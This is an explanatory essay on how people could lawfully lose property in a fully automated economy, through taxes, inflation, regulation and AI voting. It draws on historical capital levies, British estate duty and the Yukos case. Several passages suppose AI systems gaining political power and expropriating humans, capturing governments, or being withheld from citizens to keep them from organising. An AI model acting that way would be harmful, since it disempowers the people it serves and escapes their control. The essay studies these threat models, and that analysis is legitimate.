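# How people could lose their property lawfully to AIs through taxation, inflation, regulation and voting

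## The argument that people could lose their property without any law being broken

Gradual expropriation is the loss of property, or of nearly all its value, through many lawful steps, none of which formally abolishes ownership. A government can cause it through taxes, inflation, regulation or new rules about who may own what, while courts and land registries keep working normally. This matters because some writers who expect AIs to do nearly all the work also expect humans to own much of the capital and live on the returns instead of wages, protected by property law much like today's.

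A rentier lives on income from property rather than from work. A rentier's security rests on title, the legal recognition that a thing belongs to someone. Title is distinct from value, so a landlord still owns a building even if the law forbids charging rent for it. Expropriation means taking an owner's property, or nearly all its value, without full compensation, so a landlord can be expropriated while keeping title. Nominal claims are rights to a fixed sum of money, such as a bond, a deposit or an unindexed pension. Their owners can lose even if the law doesn't change, because rising prices reduce what the sum can buy.

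### The hope, and the case for relying on law

Most people now live on wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts labour's share of American GDP at around 60 per cent, where it has stayed for over a century. If AIs replaced human workers, that income would go to whoever owned the AIs. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) considers what would then happen to inequality. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow indefinitely unless redistribution or some large shock interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when capital and labour needed each other. If there are more hammers than workers can use, hammers lose value and wages rise. Full automation would remove this limit on inequality, and Patel expects the descendants of the "most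 patient and sophisticated" of today's AI investors to end up controlling all the galaxies. Trammell and Patel are worried about inequality among people, but their forecast also assumes that human heirs will keep their property for many generations after humans have stopped contributing to production, which needs a separate argument.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in 2009 on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that whether robots trade with people and respect their property matters more than whether robots are weak or have the right values. His students had mostly wanted weak robots of low status, and a workshop of experts had wanted robots with the right values. Hanson compared the choice to moving to another country, where people would look for cheap goods, useful trading partners and protection from theft, not for short, sickly inhabitants or particular survey results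 about their values. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, he argued, people should want them productive and peaceful. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will have few skills to sell and, like retirees choosing a country to retire in, will mainly need the locals to respect their property. If the robots keep the peace with humans by the same law that they use among themselves, Hanson expects humanity's "retirement income" to buy it a comfortable place, if not a central one. *Seek Peace, Not Values* repeats his case and lists trade, contract, law and treaties as the means by which people already live alongside others who look, talk and act differently.

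### Obeying the law and writing it

Hanson's argument depends on AIs that obey the law, but lawmakers can change the law. A law-abiding tax office will collect an annual land tax of 8 per cent as faithfully as one of 0.5 per cent, so obedience protects owners only as far as lawmakers want to protect them. Hanson saw part of this problem when he wrote that natives of a democracy that admits many immigrants might worry that the newcomers "could vote to overturn the law under which you prosper". Once robots are vastly more capable than humans, he relies on them using the same law for everybody, but such a law can still burden one group more than others. A heavy tax on land used to grow food would apply to AI and human landowners alike, but it would burden humans more because only they need food.

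Lawmakers could lawfully deprive people of property, or of its value, in at least four ways. A tax can take more each year than the property earns, so the owner has to sell part of it to pay. Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026) names good homes in good locations as things governments could tax more heavily. Inflation can reduce what every claim to a fixed sum of money is worth, even if every debtor pays in full. A regulation can forbid the use that made something valuable. For example, a rule could let a farmer keep the farm but reserve its water for other uses. New ownership rules can shorten how long a right lasts, change which creditors a bankrupt debtor must pay first, or lower the compensation the state owes when it takes something. If the law ever gave AIs the vote and they outnumbered human voters, the electorate could enact any of these measures.

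No country's law currently recognises an AI as an owner of property; a person or company owns the model, the computers and any money they bring in. This only partly protects people's property, because a legislature can tax, inflate the currency and regulate on the advice of AIs, or under pressure from the companies that run them, even if AIs own nothing. It is also not clear that AI ownership would be a threat. Guive Assadi, the guest on the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), thinks that AIs with their own property would have reason to leave human owners alone.

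### The landed aristocracy

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that what happened to landowners after the Industrial Revolution should worry anyone who relies on capital. Before it, a small landowning class held almost all the capital in most societies and controlled their politics. Landowners were also better placed than anyone to supply the enormous sums that industry needed for factories, canals and railways. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players or disappeared as a class. This happened through violence in many countries, but peacefully in many others.

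Millidge's explanation starts with the form that capital took. Wealth had meant farmland, but the new returns came from factories and railways and went mostly to new firms. An owner cannot simply buy a share of the whole economy when the fastest-growing firms are new, small or closed to outsiders. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that, for example, an ordinary person who was sure AI would be the next big thing had no direct way to invest in Anthropic or xAI. Landowners also had little idea what a mill would earn on a site, though they knew what the same field would yield to a tenant farmer, so they could not charge the industrialist all that the site was worth to him.

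Small losses of this kind compound. Suppose that 1 per cent of the old owners' share goes to newcomers in every round of growth. After *n* rounds the old owners hold 0.99 to the power *n* of their original share, which is about half after 69 rounds. Millidge guesses that in practice the old owners keep less than half of the value in each round. If they kept exactly half, an initial share of 100 per cent would fall to about 3 per cent in five rounds. But if the economy also doubled in every round, they would end up as rich as they started, with about 3 per cent of an economy 32 times the size. This is called dilution. An owner's share of total wealth falls because others' wealth grows faster, though nothing is taken from the owner, and property law has never guaranteed protection against it.

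Readers of Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average, and that many could live in leisure. Others replied that this counts only the survivors. It leaves out the French royal house and the Qing dynasty, and it treats Britain's tiny peerage, some 320 English and Scottish peers in 1707, as representative of a European nobility of perhaps three to four million. Nobody in the exchange had figures on what happened to the typical landowning family. Duvenaud's understanding is that the English aristocracy ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms, while Millidge thinks many descendants live better now than a powerful lord did several centuries ago. The comparison is strong evidence of dilution. Its evidence on expropriation comes from the countries that had revolutions and land reforms, where the people with power wanted the land.

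One difference between the cases favours human owners. The landowners' share of wealth shrank because factory owners and workers could keep what they earned and grew richer, whereas AIs can't own anything until the law lets them. If AIs also served their owners faithfully, the better parallel would be an industrial revolution in which the landowners' managers, engineers and mill hands all worked to enrich them. Much less wealth would then go to anyone else. Politics would be the more likely source of loss, since owners must pay taxes even if their AI managers are perfectly loyal.

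### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that politics would keep favouring people. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, as workers, and as soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. This dependence may constrain states more than voting does, but it is less visible and hard to appreciate because no one has seen a society without it. The closest example is what political scientists call a rentier state, a government that lives on outside income such as oil revenue. Such governments have less need to answer to their citizens because they can do without their taxes, and they can spend the outside income on keeping elites and the army loyal.

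A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and its security from automated forces would be in much the same position. This could happen without any AI plotting it, because companies and states adopt AIs when their rivals do. Elections could continue while politicians asked AIs what laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is.

The state would need the companies it taxes, but not their human owners. Workers can strike, whereas a data centre would keep running and producing tax revenue after a new law transferred its shares to somebody else. Owners could threaten to move their capital abroad, which would give them some leverage as long as another country offered better terms. Duvenaud's example of a class that production does not need is the extended royal family of Saudi Arabia, whose many cousins hold comfortable make-work posts and have very little freedom to act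 politically. They depend on the ruler's favour, which gives them less security than a right would.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critically examines two scenarios, one of which is *Gradual Disempowerment*, and points out that accounts of this type commonly assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled while people still did a good part of the work, states would still need them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why society could not deal with such problems as they emerge. It also asks whether handing decisions to aligned AIs (AIs that reliably pursue what people want) would be bad at all, given how selfish and incompetent humans can be.

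Duvenaud grants that good advice from such AIs is the biggest reason for hope. But he says that people can all see a disaster coming, such as a world war, and still fail to coordinate against it. He adds that governments may keep fully loyal AIs for themselves and leave citizens with versions that will not help them organise against the state. The chance to correct mistakes along the way matters a good deal for property, because expropriation by small steps gives people time to notice, and a legislature that passes a tax can repeal it. Whether it would repeal the tax depends on how much the owners' votes still count by then.

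### Land, energy and the cost of keeping people

Duvenaud also argues that human property could deprive others of scarce resources. He expects a long and pleasant period first, in which services become cheap and people enjoy their luxury apartments under little pressure. But the machine economy keeps doubling, and at some point land or energy becomes scarce again. By then, the space and power used by a family on its one acre could run perhaps millions of virtual beings, whom the rest of society may find more sympathetic and deserving. The family's way of life begins to look "criminally decadent". He notes that there is already a lawful way to take such property, since people today defend land and property taxes on the ground that they push older owners out of houses larger than they need and make room for young families.

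Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, objected that Earth holds a negligible share of the solar system's resources, so AIs would give up almost nothing by leaving people a permanent portion of it. Duvenaud asked who would be on the other side of that agreement. A single authority might keep its promise, much as a unified government can protect a forest where monkeys live beside a growing city. But if expansion happens piecemeal, some neighbour will always have a strong interest in the next plot. He also admitted that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not go on collecting some small rent forever. The argument therefore identifies a motive for expropriation and a familiar way to do it, but does not establish how likely it is.

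### Whether a peaceful loss would be a bad one

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks it need not be bad if humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making peacefully and lawfully falls, eventually to a very low level. He finds the history of the aristocracy reassuring, because most industrial wealth was new and did not come at the landowners' expense, so individual landowners could prosper while their class declined. He also thinks it wrong to deny freedom to a sophisticated mind because it is not biological, when parents accept that their children will grow up and take over. On the safety of people's property, he points out that any individual today is helpless against the rest of society combined but does not live in fear, because society maintains a legal order that protects individuals.

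Duvenaud finds this too trusting. He argues that if people lose their say, it would be a coincidence if the result were a future they would have endorsed, and that competition by default favours whatever grows fastest.

Barnett would not call it peaceful if AIs stole all of humanity's wealth and left people dramatically poorer, or if they completely subverted the legal process until humans had lost all their rights. His definition leaves room for a case in between, in which a legislature follows its own procedures and takes most of what human owners have through taxes and rules that bind everyone. Nobody steals anything, and the owners formally keep their rights. Whether this loss is more like the aristocrats' decline or the thefts he rules out depends on how much the owners have left to live on, which cannot be determined from their share of a fast-growing economy alone.

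## How to measure a loss that leaves the title untouched

Judging what owners have left to live on requires an example portfolio and a way to count what taxes and inflation remove from it each year. In this example, an imaginary human owner holds 100 units of wealth, with 40 in shares, 30 in land and housing, 20 in bonds and deposits, and 10 in pension claims. The owner has no debts and no wage.

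### How the example holding compares with real households

The example holding's mix is close to what Americans own on average. The Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026) puts the assets of American households and nonprofit organisations at $217.8 trillion at the end of June 2026, of which about $173 trillion falls into the holding's four categories.

| Kind of property | Example holding | US total, trillions of dollars | Share of the four categories |
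|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, including those in funds and retirement accounts | 40 | 74.0 | 43% |
| Owner-occupied housing and its land | 30 | 49.8 | 29% |
| Deposits, money market funds and debt securities | 20 | 32.5 | 19% |
| Pensions that promise a set income | 10 | 16.7 | 10% |

The other $44.8 trillion includes unincorporated businesses and durable goods such as cars. American households also owe $21.9 trillion, mostly on mortgages. The mix changes with the stock market, and at the end of 2022 shares made up only 31 per cent of the four categories.

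Few households are close to the average, however. The poorer half of American households own 1.1 per cent of shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). Their combined net worth was about $4.3 trillion in mid-2026, or roughly 2 per cent of the total, according to the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026). These figures are partly projections, because the underlying survey takes place every three years and statisticians estimate the quarters between surveys and after the latest one, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*.

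Trammell and Patel note that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. These people have no property to lose, but they also couldn't live as rentiers. Real estate, usually a home, makes up about half of the combined wealth of the poorest half of Americans. A tax on housing that took a modest part of the example holding could therefore take most of what a family in that half owns.

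### The real after-tax return

The real after-tax return is what a holding earns in a year once tax and inflation have taken their part. For money in a bank it is roughly

i(1 − t) − p − w

where i is the interest rate, t the rate of income tax, p the rate of inflation and w the rate of an annual tax on wealth. For shares, i stands for dividends plus any rise in price. For a house it stands for the rent, or the rent that an owner saves by living there, plus any rise in price.

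Suppose a deposit pays 5 per cent interest, income tax takes 40 per cent of the interest, prices rise by 4 per cent and the wealth tax is 1 per cent. The saver keeps 3 points of interest after income tax, loses 4 to inflation and 1 to the wealth tax, and ends the year 2 per cent poorer. Before tax, the deposit earned a real return of 1 per cent. Income tax took 2 points and the wealth tax took 1, so the two taxes took three times the real return. Income tax alone exceeded the real return because it falls on all the interest, including the part that only makes up for inflation.

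At −2 per cent a year, the deposit loses half its purchasing power in about 34 years, even if the saver withdraws nothing. (The exact figure is about 35 years, because the formula adds percentages that in fact multiply.) A rentier has to withdraw money to live on. One who starts with 100 units and withdraws 3 units' worth of purchasing power each year will run out after about 25 years. Without the two taxes, the money would last about 40 years.

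If the 20 units of bonds and deposits in the example holding earned this return and everything else kept its real value, the whole holding would be worth 90 units after 34 years. A pensioner who held only deposits would have lost half, so the harm from the same law depends on what each person owns.

*The case for and against individual net wealth taxes*, by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, measures the burden of tax in a similar way. It subtracts the real return after tax from the real return before tax, then divides the difference by the real return before tax. At 100 per cent, tax takes the whole real return, and above that, savings shrink in real terms. The deposit above would score 300 per cent. Under the rules in force in July 2016, the OECD found rates above 100 per cent in both France and Spain for people who paid the top rates of income and wealth tax.

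France and Spain had working courts and elections at the time, so a country can push the real return below zero while its legal system keeps working. But these rates applied to the richest people, and no country with a wealth tax applied it to pension savings. In January 2018, France replaced its general wealth tax with one on real estate.

The burden of a wealth tax depends on the property's return as well as the tax rate. In the OECD's example, a fortune of €10 million earns 4 per cent, or €400,000 a year. An income tax of 30 per cent takes €120,000, and so does a wealth tax of 1.2 per cent. If the return falls to zero, the owner owes no income tax but still owes €120,000 in wealth tax, which has to come from savings or a sale. If AI raised the return to 20 per cent, the same wealth tax would be a minor expense. It would still be a heavy burden for someone whose property had not benefited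 from the boom, such as the owner of an old house in a town that had lost its jobs.

### When the price falls at once

Yearly returns can miss a one-time fall in the price of an asset. If a plot of land brings in 4 units of rent a year and buyers want a 4 per cent return, they will pay 100 units for it. If the legislature then introduces a permanent tax of 1 per cent of the land's value, and rents and the return that buyers want stay the same, the price falls to 80. A buyer at that price collects 4 units of rent, pays 0.8 in tax and keeps 3.2, which is again 4 per cent.

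The person who owned the land when news of the tax came out lost 20 units at once and can't recover the loss by selling, because the lower price already reflects all the future tax. For the same reason, the new buyer loses nothing by the tax. The OECD expects this effect on house prices to be strong, since owners can't easily reduce the supply of housing and land when taxes rise. It adds that a tax cut gives a windfall to whoever owns the asset at the time. Repealing a tax after twenty years may therefore benefit the current owners rather than the people who bore the loss.

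An asset's price can fall while the income from it rises. Trammell and Patel expect automation to raise the dividends from a broad fund of shares, while share prices might fall. An owner who lived on the dividends would be better off, and would lose only if they had to sell.

### Real wealth, share of wealth and what wealth buys

American figures show that an owner's real wealth can rise while their share of total wealth falls. The Congressional Budget Office found that total family wealth, adjusted for inflation, tripled between 1989 and 2019. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2022), the wealth of the poorer half rose by 65 per cent, from $1.4 trillion to $2.3 trillion, and that of families between the 51st and 90th percentiles rose by 137 per cent. Yet the poorer half's share of all wealth fell from 4 to 2 per cent, and the share of the group above them fell from a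 third to 26 per cent, because the wealth of the richest tenth rose by 240 per cent.

Both groups had more real wealth than in 1989, though the number of families had also grown, so the gain per family was smaller than these totals suggest. The falling shares don't support the conclusion CBS News drew from the same analysis, that most Americans were "far worse financially than they were three decades ago".

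The trend in shares also depends on what counts as wealth. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Total Assets Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026), which does not subtract debts, shows a rise from 7.2 per cent in 1989 to 8.6 per cent in 1995, then a fall to 5.3 per cent in early 2026. The Congressional Budget Office began to count future benefits from Social Security, the American state pension, as wealth. On that basis the poorer half held 6 per cent in both 1989 and 2022, according to Fortune (2024). The choice of measure matters a great deal for these families because much of what they can count on is promised benefits, which Congress can change by ordinary legislation.

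A holding can also keep its real value and still buy less of what its owner needs. Statisticians work out real wealth with a price index, an average over many goods and services. If AI made services and manufactured goods very cheap while land and energy became scarce, the average could stay flat as food became expensive. (A government can also change the index itself.)

Suppose the example holding grows by 5 per cent a year in real terms after its owner draws an income of 4 per cent. In the first year the income is 4 units, and food and energy cost 1 of them. If food and energy prices then rose by 10 per cent a year relative to the index, food and energy would cost the owner's entire income after about 30 years, even though the owner would be more than four times as rich as at the start by the usual measure. If land prices rose at the same rate, the holding would buy only 39 per cent as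 much land after 20 years as it did at first.

A typical home gives its owner less of the protection that comes from owning land than its price suggests. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people, and they expect both to matter less in an automated economy. Someone with 30 units in a suburban house may therefore own very little of what becomes scarce.

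### Dilution and expropriation

Suppose humans own half of all wealth, 50 units out of 100. Their real holdings grow by 5 per cent a year, and total wealth grows by 20 per cent. After 20 years, their holdings have grown to about 133 units, but total wealth has reached about 3,834, so the human share has fallen to about 3.5 per cent.

This is dilution, not expropriation, because no law has changed and human owners are much richer than before. Trammell and Patel report that private firms, which most investors can't buy into, held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now.

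Fast growth can also hide a heavy tax. If a government took 4 per cent of human holdings each year in the same example, they would grow by 1 per cent a year instead of 5 and reach 61 units after 20 years. The owners would still be 22 per cent richer than at the start, and their share would have collapsed with or without the tax. But they would have had 133 units without the tax, so it cost them 54 per cent of their wealth. The effect of a legal measure should therefore be judged against what the same holding would have been worth without it. The tax is still not confiscatory, since the property earns more than the tax takes. If the government spent the revenue on the owners' own medical care, their net loss would be smaller.

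Dilution may still make later expropriation easier. The OECD lists power among the benefits of wealth besides income. Owners with 3.5 per cent of all wealth can pay for far less lobbying and litigation, relative to everyone else, than owners with 50 per cent. A government would also worry less about their threat to move their money abroad.

But a small share is also less worth taking. Seizing everything humans own would double everyone else's wealth if humans owned half of all wealth, but would add less than 4 per cent if they owned 3.5 per cent. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the humans own. Others would have little reason to take a small stake in a vast stock market, but the same share of total wealth could include most of the good farmland on Earth, which they would still have a motive to take.

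### A checklist for judging a measure

The arithmetic gives the size of a loss. Five further questions help to judge how close a particular law comes to expropriation.

- Who bears it? The person who pays a tax may not be the one who lost by it, as with the buyer of the taxed land. A law that names no group can also fall mostly on one, like the tax on land used to grow food.
- Could the owner have foreseen it? Someone who buys land at 80 units knowing about the tax has little to complain of. A capital levy, a one-off tax on the stock of wealth, works differently. The OECD notes its appeal to economists, which is that it taxes wealth people have already built up, so they can't respond by saving less. That appeal depends on surprise. The OECD also says that few such levies have succeeded in practice.
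- What compensation does the owner get, and in what money? A state might pay for land worth 100 units with a bond that pays 100 in twenty years and no interest. If prices rise by 4 per cent a year, the payment will buy what 46 units buy today.
- Can the owner leave, and take the property along? Shares and deposits can often move abroad. The 30 units of land and housing in the example holding have to stay, and so do pension rights that depend on the home state.
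- Who can repeal it? A bare majority in a legislature can undo most taxes, provided that owners' votes still count for enough to produce one.

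## Taxation: when a tax takes the property itself

A surprise tax on wealth can't discourage saving that people have already done. A government that needs money therefore has a reason to promise low taxes and then tax wealth heavily once people have saved. Economists call this the capital levy problem.

Fischer (1980), in *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government*, studied this problem in a two-period model, and the lecture notes *Dynamic (Time) Inconsistency* go through the steps. In the first period the government announces its taxes and households decide how much to save. In the second period the government can change the taxes. The capital already exists whatever the tax, but people can still work less, so the government does best by taxing capital and leaving labour untaxed. Households expect this and save less from the start. They end up worse off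 than if the government had been bound by its promise, even though it wanted only what was good for them.

Suppose households save 100 units when they expect a tax of 20 per cent, and 25 units when they expect 70 per cent. If the government can bind itself to 20 per cent, it collects 20 and the households keep 80. If it can't, they expect 70 per cent and save only 25, so it collects 17.5 and they keep 7.5.

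In practice, a government has some reason to keep its word, because breaking it could discourage people from saving in the future. Rentiers have little to withhold in response to a tax. They do no work, so they can't work less, and those who spend all their income already add nothing to the capital stock. Owners who reinvest have more to withhold. Trammell and Patel point out that under full automation, growth would come from accumulating capital, so a fall in saving would slow growth permanently, whereas today the slowdown isn't permanent. But a government that collected the tax in shares would own part of the companies and could reinvest the profits itself.

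Owners can also move their capital abroad. Equipment mostly stays where it is, but when it wears out, its owners can build the replacement in another country. Trammell and Patel imagine two countries with equal amounts of capital, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5 per cent a year and all new investment goes to the other country, that country will have twice as much capital after about a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent, this takes a year at most. With returns that high, owners' threat to leave would be stronger than it is today, unless countries agreed on a common tax. Landowners could not make this threat, because they cannot move their land.

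O'Donovan (2021), in *One-off wealth taxes*, doubts that democracies have much incentive to tax the wealthy, because such taxes are often unpopular even with people who would never pay them. Iceland and Ireland extended "temporary" wealth taxes after the 2008 financial crisis, but let them expire soon after a backlash. He adds that this check depends on voters staying sceptical of such taxes, and it would depend even more on who the voters were.

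### What capital levies have taken

Eichengreen (1989), in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice*, argued that democracy protects owners from a capital levy because they are sure to object, and the resulting delay gives them time to move capital out of the country. He thought that levies had succeeded only in cases like Japan after the Second World War, where the occupation suppressed parts of the democratic process. Keen (2013), on the International Monetary Fund's blog, agreed that levies had rarely raised much. He added that when a government imposes a surprise levy, people may distrust all its other tax promises.

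O'Donovan objects that Eichengreen looked almost entirely at levies after the First World War. Most of the levies that European countries introduced after the Second World War raised much more money and met less hostility. They usually taxed what people had owned on a past date, so owners had no time to rearrange their property, and wartime controls on moving money abroad were still in force. This suggests that what protects owners is the difficulty of collecting the tax in time. Trammell and Patel hope that AI monitoring might help countries enforce a common tax on capital, but the same monitoring would also make a hostile tax harder to escape.

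Some levies fell on people with little political power. *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment* (Brassac, 2026) mentions the levy Czechoslovakia aimed at its German minority after the First World War, Nazi Germany's 1938 levy on Jews and Turkey's 1942 levy on non-Muslims.

Japan's levy had the highest rates. *The Capital Levy Law* (1946) taxed what individuals and families had owned that March. The first 100,000 yen was exempt, and the wealth above it was divided into fourteen slices, taxed at rates that rose from 25 per cent to 90 per cent on anything over 15 million yen. Each rate applied only to its own slice, so the share that owners kept fell gradually as their wealth rose.

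| Taxable wealth, yen | Levy, yen | Share the owner kept |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 17,000 | 89% |
| 300,000 | 96,000 | 68% |
| 1,000,000 | 541,000 | 46% |
| 15,000,000 | 12,116,000 | 19% |
| 100,000,000 | 88,616,000 | 11% |

The law made evasion difficult. Apart from small gifts, property that someone had given away since mid-November 1945 still counted as theirs. If someone had sold property too cheaply, the shortfall in the price counted as theirs too. According to O'Donovan, the government could also buy any asset at its owner's declared value, so an owner who understated the value risked losing the asset for that sum.

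Japan's Ministry of Finance counts only 48 cases at the top rate and thinks the levy probably hit people with between 300,000 and one million yen hardest. Bank deposits were the largest item taxed, followed by houses. Most people paid by handing over property, and even the imperial family had to pay. The levy raised over 10 per cent of national income in the year of collection, by O'Donovan's figures. It was one of several causes of the collapse of large Japanese fortunes. Moriguchi and Saez (2010) found that the income share of the richest 1 per cent had already fallen steeply during the war, amid government intervention, inflation and destruction. Hirota's *Capital Levy and the Dissolution of Landlordism* studies how the levy and the land reform together ended the landlord class.

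In the same autumn, Japan used a tax to cancel compensation it owed companies and individuals for war losses and for businesses it had closed. It taxed each claim at 100 per cent above an allowance of 10,000 to 50,000 yen, and let claimants set the tax against what the state owed them. By 1952 this tax had brought in about 57 billion yen. Holders of government bonds or state pensions are in a similar position, because the government that owes them money can also tax it.

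A tax can take much less from owners than its rate suggests, as West Germany's levy of 1952 did. It charged 50 per cent of property's value in June 1948, with few exemptions. The rate was symbolic, since half seemed a fair division between people who had lost their property in the war and people who had not. But owners had thirty years to pay. On property worth 100 marks, the bill of 50 marks came to about 1.7 marks a year before interest, so someone whose property earned 4 or 5 per cent could pay out of income without selling anything.

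The burden also shrank every year, because the law fixed the interest in money terms while Germany had steady inflation and very fast growth. O'Donovan reports that revenue fell from over 2.3 per cent of GDP at the start to about 1.3 per cent by the mid-1950s and below 1 per cent by the early 1960s. Relative to the economy, the total bill was still much larger than Japan's. Brassac puts it at about 60 per cent of a year's national income, and O'Donovan cites an older estimate of 71.4 per cent. The revenue helped pay for housing, loans and pensions for refugees and others who had lost everything, and it had public support.

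France's levy of 1945 lost real value even faster. It took up to 20 per cent of wealth and up to 100 per cent of wartime gains, and the bills totalled about 12 per cent of national income. But prices were rising by around 50 per cent a year, so anyone who paid a year late paid a third less in real terms. Brassac calculates that payments were only about 3.2 per cent of national income and that, for most people, the levy worked like an extra income tax. A legislature that wanted the full amount could have linked the bills to prices.

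### Britain's high rates and the wealth they missed

Britain decided against a post-war levy and relied on annual taxes and taxes at death. *A Taxing Inheritance* (2026), a paper from the IEA, a free-market think tank, traces British death taxes back to 1694. The *Finance Act, 1894* introduced estate duty, a tax on what people left when they died, with a top rate of 8 per cent on estates above £1 million. By the 1950s the top rate was around 80 per cent.

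A fortune taxed at 8 per cent has to grow by about 0.3 per cent a year, after other taxes and spending, to recover within a generation of thirty years. One taxed at 80 per cent has to grow fivefold in that time, or about 5.5 per cent a year. If a family's fortune grew at 3 per cent a year and was taxed at the full 80 per cent at each death, each generation would have about half as much as the one before.

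Few rich families seem to have paid the full 80 per cent. In *The hidden wealth of English dynasties, 1892–2016*, Cummins calculated how much wealth was missing from the records of all wealth left at death in England from 1892 to 1992, using estimates of what that wealth should have earned. He found that elites concealed about 35 per cent of their inheritance. Families with more hidden wealth were more likely to appear in leaked lists of offshore accounts, and their descendants tended to live in more expensive areas and to have studied at Oxford or Cambridge. Hidden wealth accounts for at least 28 per cent of the measured fall in the richest people's share of wealth.

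Cummins counts as hidden all wealth that the tax authorities could not see at death, including legal trusts, lifetime gifts and charitable donations, so his figure doesn't measure crime. It does show how much room the rules left for avoiding the tax. A family that kept 35 per cent of its wealth out of the estate and paid 80 per cent on the rest would lose 52 per cent of the total and keep 48 per cent, rather than the 20 per cent implied by the official rate.

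Income tax reached even higher rates. Tax Policy Associates (2025) gives the top British rates in 1975 as 83 per cent on earnings and 98 per cent on investment income. A saver at the top rate who earned 10 per cent on a deposit kept 0.2 per cent, so any inflation above that reduced the deposit's real value. But a minister told Parliament that only about 12,000 people, counting married couples as one, would pay 98 per cent on some of their income, and that raising the rate from 93 per cent would bring in £5 million a year (Hansard, 1974). That implies only about £100 million of income taxed at the top rate, or roughly £8,000 each.

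People with wealth had good reason to avoid such income, for example by buying assets that rose in price instead of paying dividends. Tax Policy Associates denies that the rich paid more tax in the 1970s, and notes that the share of income tax paid by the top 1 per cent rose as the top rate came down. Part of that rise may reflect higher incomes at the top, so it is weaker evidence of avoidance than Cummins's estate records. By the tax year 1979–80, after a change of government, the highest rate on investment income had fallen from 98 per cent to 75 per cent (Hansard 1979).

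British owners could wait for an election and hire good lawyers in the meantime. Both defences would be weaker if AIs drafted the tax code and checked every return, since loopholes survive partly because tax officials have limited time and skill. Estate duty could also become a selective tax. If the law ever let AIs own property, a tax charged when an owner dies would fall almost entirely on humans, even if the law never named them.

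### Yukos and the power to enforce

A government can also ruin an owner at ordinary tax rates, by demanding back taxes and penalties. From late 2003, Russia's tax authorities reopened the accounts of Yukos, one of the country's largest oil companies. They argued that it had used sham trading companies in low-tax regions, and claimed more than $20 billion in tax, interest and penalties. The state froze the company's assets while demanding quick payment, and in December 2004 it auctioned off the main oil-producing subsidiary, which the state company Rosneft soon acquired. Russian courts upheld the claims, and Yukos went bankrupt in 2006.

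International judges reached different conclusions about Russia's motive. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that some of the penalties were unlawful and the enforcement too hasty, but it accepted much of the underlying tax claim and didn't find that Russia had used it as a pretext. In 2014 an arbitral tribunal in The Hague concluded that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, and awarded the majority shareholders about $50 billion. A Dutch court annulled the award in 2016, an appeal court restored it in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's final appeal in October 2025.

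The shareholders won the legal argument more than twenty years after the auction, but they still had to find Russian state property that foreign courts would let them seize. They could bring the case under an investment treaty only because they held their shares through companies abroad. A Russian pensioner with a few Yukos shares could not use the treaty. If AIs and the companies that run them had captured every major government, nobody could count on finding a neutral court abroad.

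### Could a land tax drive people out?

In online debates, some people fear that AIs would vote for land taxes that humans can't pay. In one version, a flat could hold several hundred server racks, so a tax based on its most profitable use would be far more than its resident could pay. The AIs in this scenario are Georgists, followers of the nineteenth-century writer Henry George, who wanted governments to tax the rental value of land. In a more extreme version, AIs tax atoms, including those in human bodies. The usual reply is that people can own shares, which would grow with the economy and cover the tax.

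Suppose someone lives on a plot that would rent for 10,000 a year. If buyers want a return of 5 per cent and expect the rent to stay the same, the plot is worth 200,000. Then a data centre company wants the site, and the plot's rental value rises to 200,000 a year. Without a tax, the plot would be worth 4 million. If the legislature introduces a permanent tax of 80 per cent on rental value, the owner owes 160,000 a year. A buyer who rented out the plot would keep 40,000 a year, so it would sell for 800,000.

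| Tax on rental value | Yearly tax | Price of the plot | Share of a similar plot the seller could rent forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4,000,000 | 100% |
| 50% | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 50% |
| 80% | 160,000 | 800,000 | 20% |
| 95% | 190,000 | 200,000 | 5% |
| 99% | 198,000 | 40,000 | 1% |

An owner with no other income has to sell. Deferring the tax would help only briefly, because at 5 per cent interest the debt would exceed the price of the plot in less than five years. But the owner keeps 800,000 after the sale, four times what the plot was worth before the boom, and would end up with less than that earlier value only if the tax were above 95 per cent. Without the tax, the owner would have had 3.2 million more, which is 80 per cent of the plot's current value.

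The value of the 800,000 to the owner depends on the price of other land. Invested at 5 per cent, it brings in 40,000 a year. If land in the next town still rents for 10,000 a plot, the owner can rent four plots like the old one, so the tax has forced them to move but hasn't made them poor. If land has become twenty times as expensive everywhere, 40,000 rents only a fifth of such a plot. Buying another whole plot doesn't help, because it comes with the same tax bill. A family could therefore have more money than ever and still be unable to afford as much land to live on as before. At a tax of 99 per cent, it could afford a hundredth of its old plot.

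So the outcome depends on whether machines use some of the land or nearly all of it. Trammell and Patel put the share of income that goes to owners of natural resources at no more than 5 per cent today, and think it may stay low for a long time. If so, people could still find cheap places to move to for many years. But they expect the share to rise towards 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, and then there might be no cheap places left.

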